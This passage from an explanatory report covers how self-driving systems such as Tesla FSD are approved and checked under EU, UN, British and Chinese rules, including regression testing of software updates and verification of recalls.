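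EU states may vote on FSD at a committee meeting on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval requires at least 15 states representing 65% of the population. If the committee rejects the system, RDW must withdraw its approval within six months. If the committee approves it, the Commission must adapt the rules to FSD, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Other manufacturers could then use the same rules. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission still wants technical changes first.

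ETSC wants the tests and their results made public, and it doubts that FSD needs an exemption. It points to Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which was designed for the version of Regulation 171 that applies in the EU from January 2027. Nvidia, which supplies the software, says the system combines an end-to-end network with a conventional safety system running alongside it. If ETSC and Nvidia are both right, a learned driver can meet fixed rules when other software enforces them.

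### UN, British and Chinese rules

Regulation 171 doesn't cover cars that drive themselves. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for such cars, in two nearly identical documents. Under one, UN Regulation 185, participating countries accept each other's approvals. The other, for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, has no such provision, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

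The rules require a company to provide a safety case, have its safety management system audited, and test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The company must keep monitoring its cars after release, and the cars must record safety data. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and can't rely on learning that changes it while it drives. Tesla and Waymo should be able to meet that last requirement, because their networks normally keep the same parameters between updates.

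Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure. This suits learned systems but leaves much to the judgement of the authority examining the safety case. Where countries accept each other's approvals, one lenient authority could let a weak system into many of them. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

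Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent drivers as its benchmark, a stricter standard than the average driver. The government authorises each type of vehicle, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services from 2026.

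China requires cars to be approved before sale. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for use on specified roads. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that by June 2026 officials had finished drafting a mandatory national standard for automated driving, which was awaiting approval. The draft includes standard test scenarios, which make cars easier to compare. But companies can train their systems for scenarios they know in advance, so examiners should keep some secret.

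### Checking each update

An approval applies to software that the company will soon replace. Before each release, engineers run *regression tests* to find situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes, and the new one fixes 90 of those failures but fails 40 other scenes. The total falls to 50, but the car now makes 40 mistakes that it didn't make before, and one of them could involve school buses.

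Engineers therefore need to examine each new failure and how serious it is. They also need fresh scenes, because if they keep adjusting the network until it passes the same 10,000, the results will become less and less reliable as a guide to how it handles other situations.

NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents about poor visibility often use "regressions" as a measure. In July 2026 it asked Tesla to define the term and say whether the definition had changed. For each relevant update, it also asked how much Tesla expected crashes to fall, how much they actually fell, and whether Tesla would file a recall. Those answers would show whether Tesla's tests predict what happens on the road, but no reply is public.

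American companies can release an update without approval. If the update fixes a safety defect, they must file a recall, even when cars download the fix overnight. China has tightened its rules since 2025, and carmakers there must file updates with the authorities before releasing them.

In Europe and other places that apply UN Regulation 156, carmakers must have an audited process for updates. If an update affects something the approval covers, they must go back to the authority before releasing it. RDW examined both of Tesla's November updates. It treated the lower speed margin as one of several "minor changes" that left the approval valid, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), and informed the states that had recognised the approval. The second update made attention warnings appear earlier and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch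 regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that RDW tested this update on a track and on public roads and found no unforeseen effects.

These changes were fairly easy to check because they affect known settings, whereas a retrained network could change the car's behaviour in any situation. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that one of RDW's tasks after approval is to assess how updates affect the exemptions, but they don't explain how large a change would require a new examination. A version with ten times as many parameters ought to require one.

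Regulators must also check that a remedy has worked, as NHTSA is doing with Waymo's school-bus recall and Tesla's Autopilot recall. If a failure is rare, a week without one is little evidence that it has been fixed. A fleet that meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week would need about 12 weeks without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 20,000 or higher with 95% confidence, and the company would have to count every stopped school bus its cars met.
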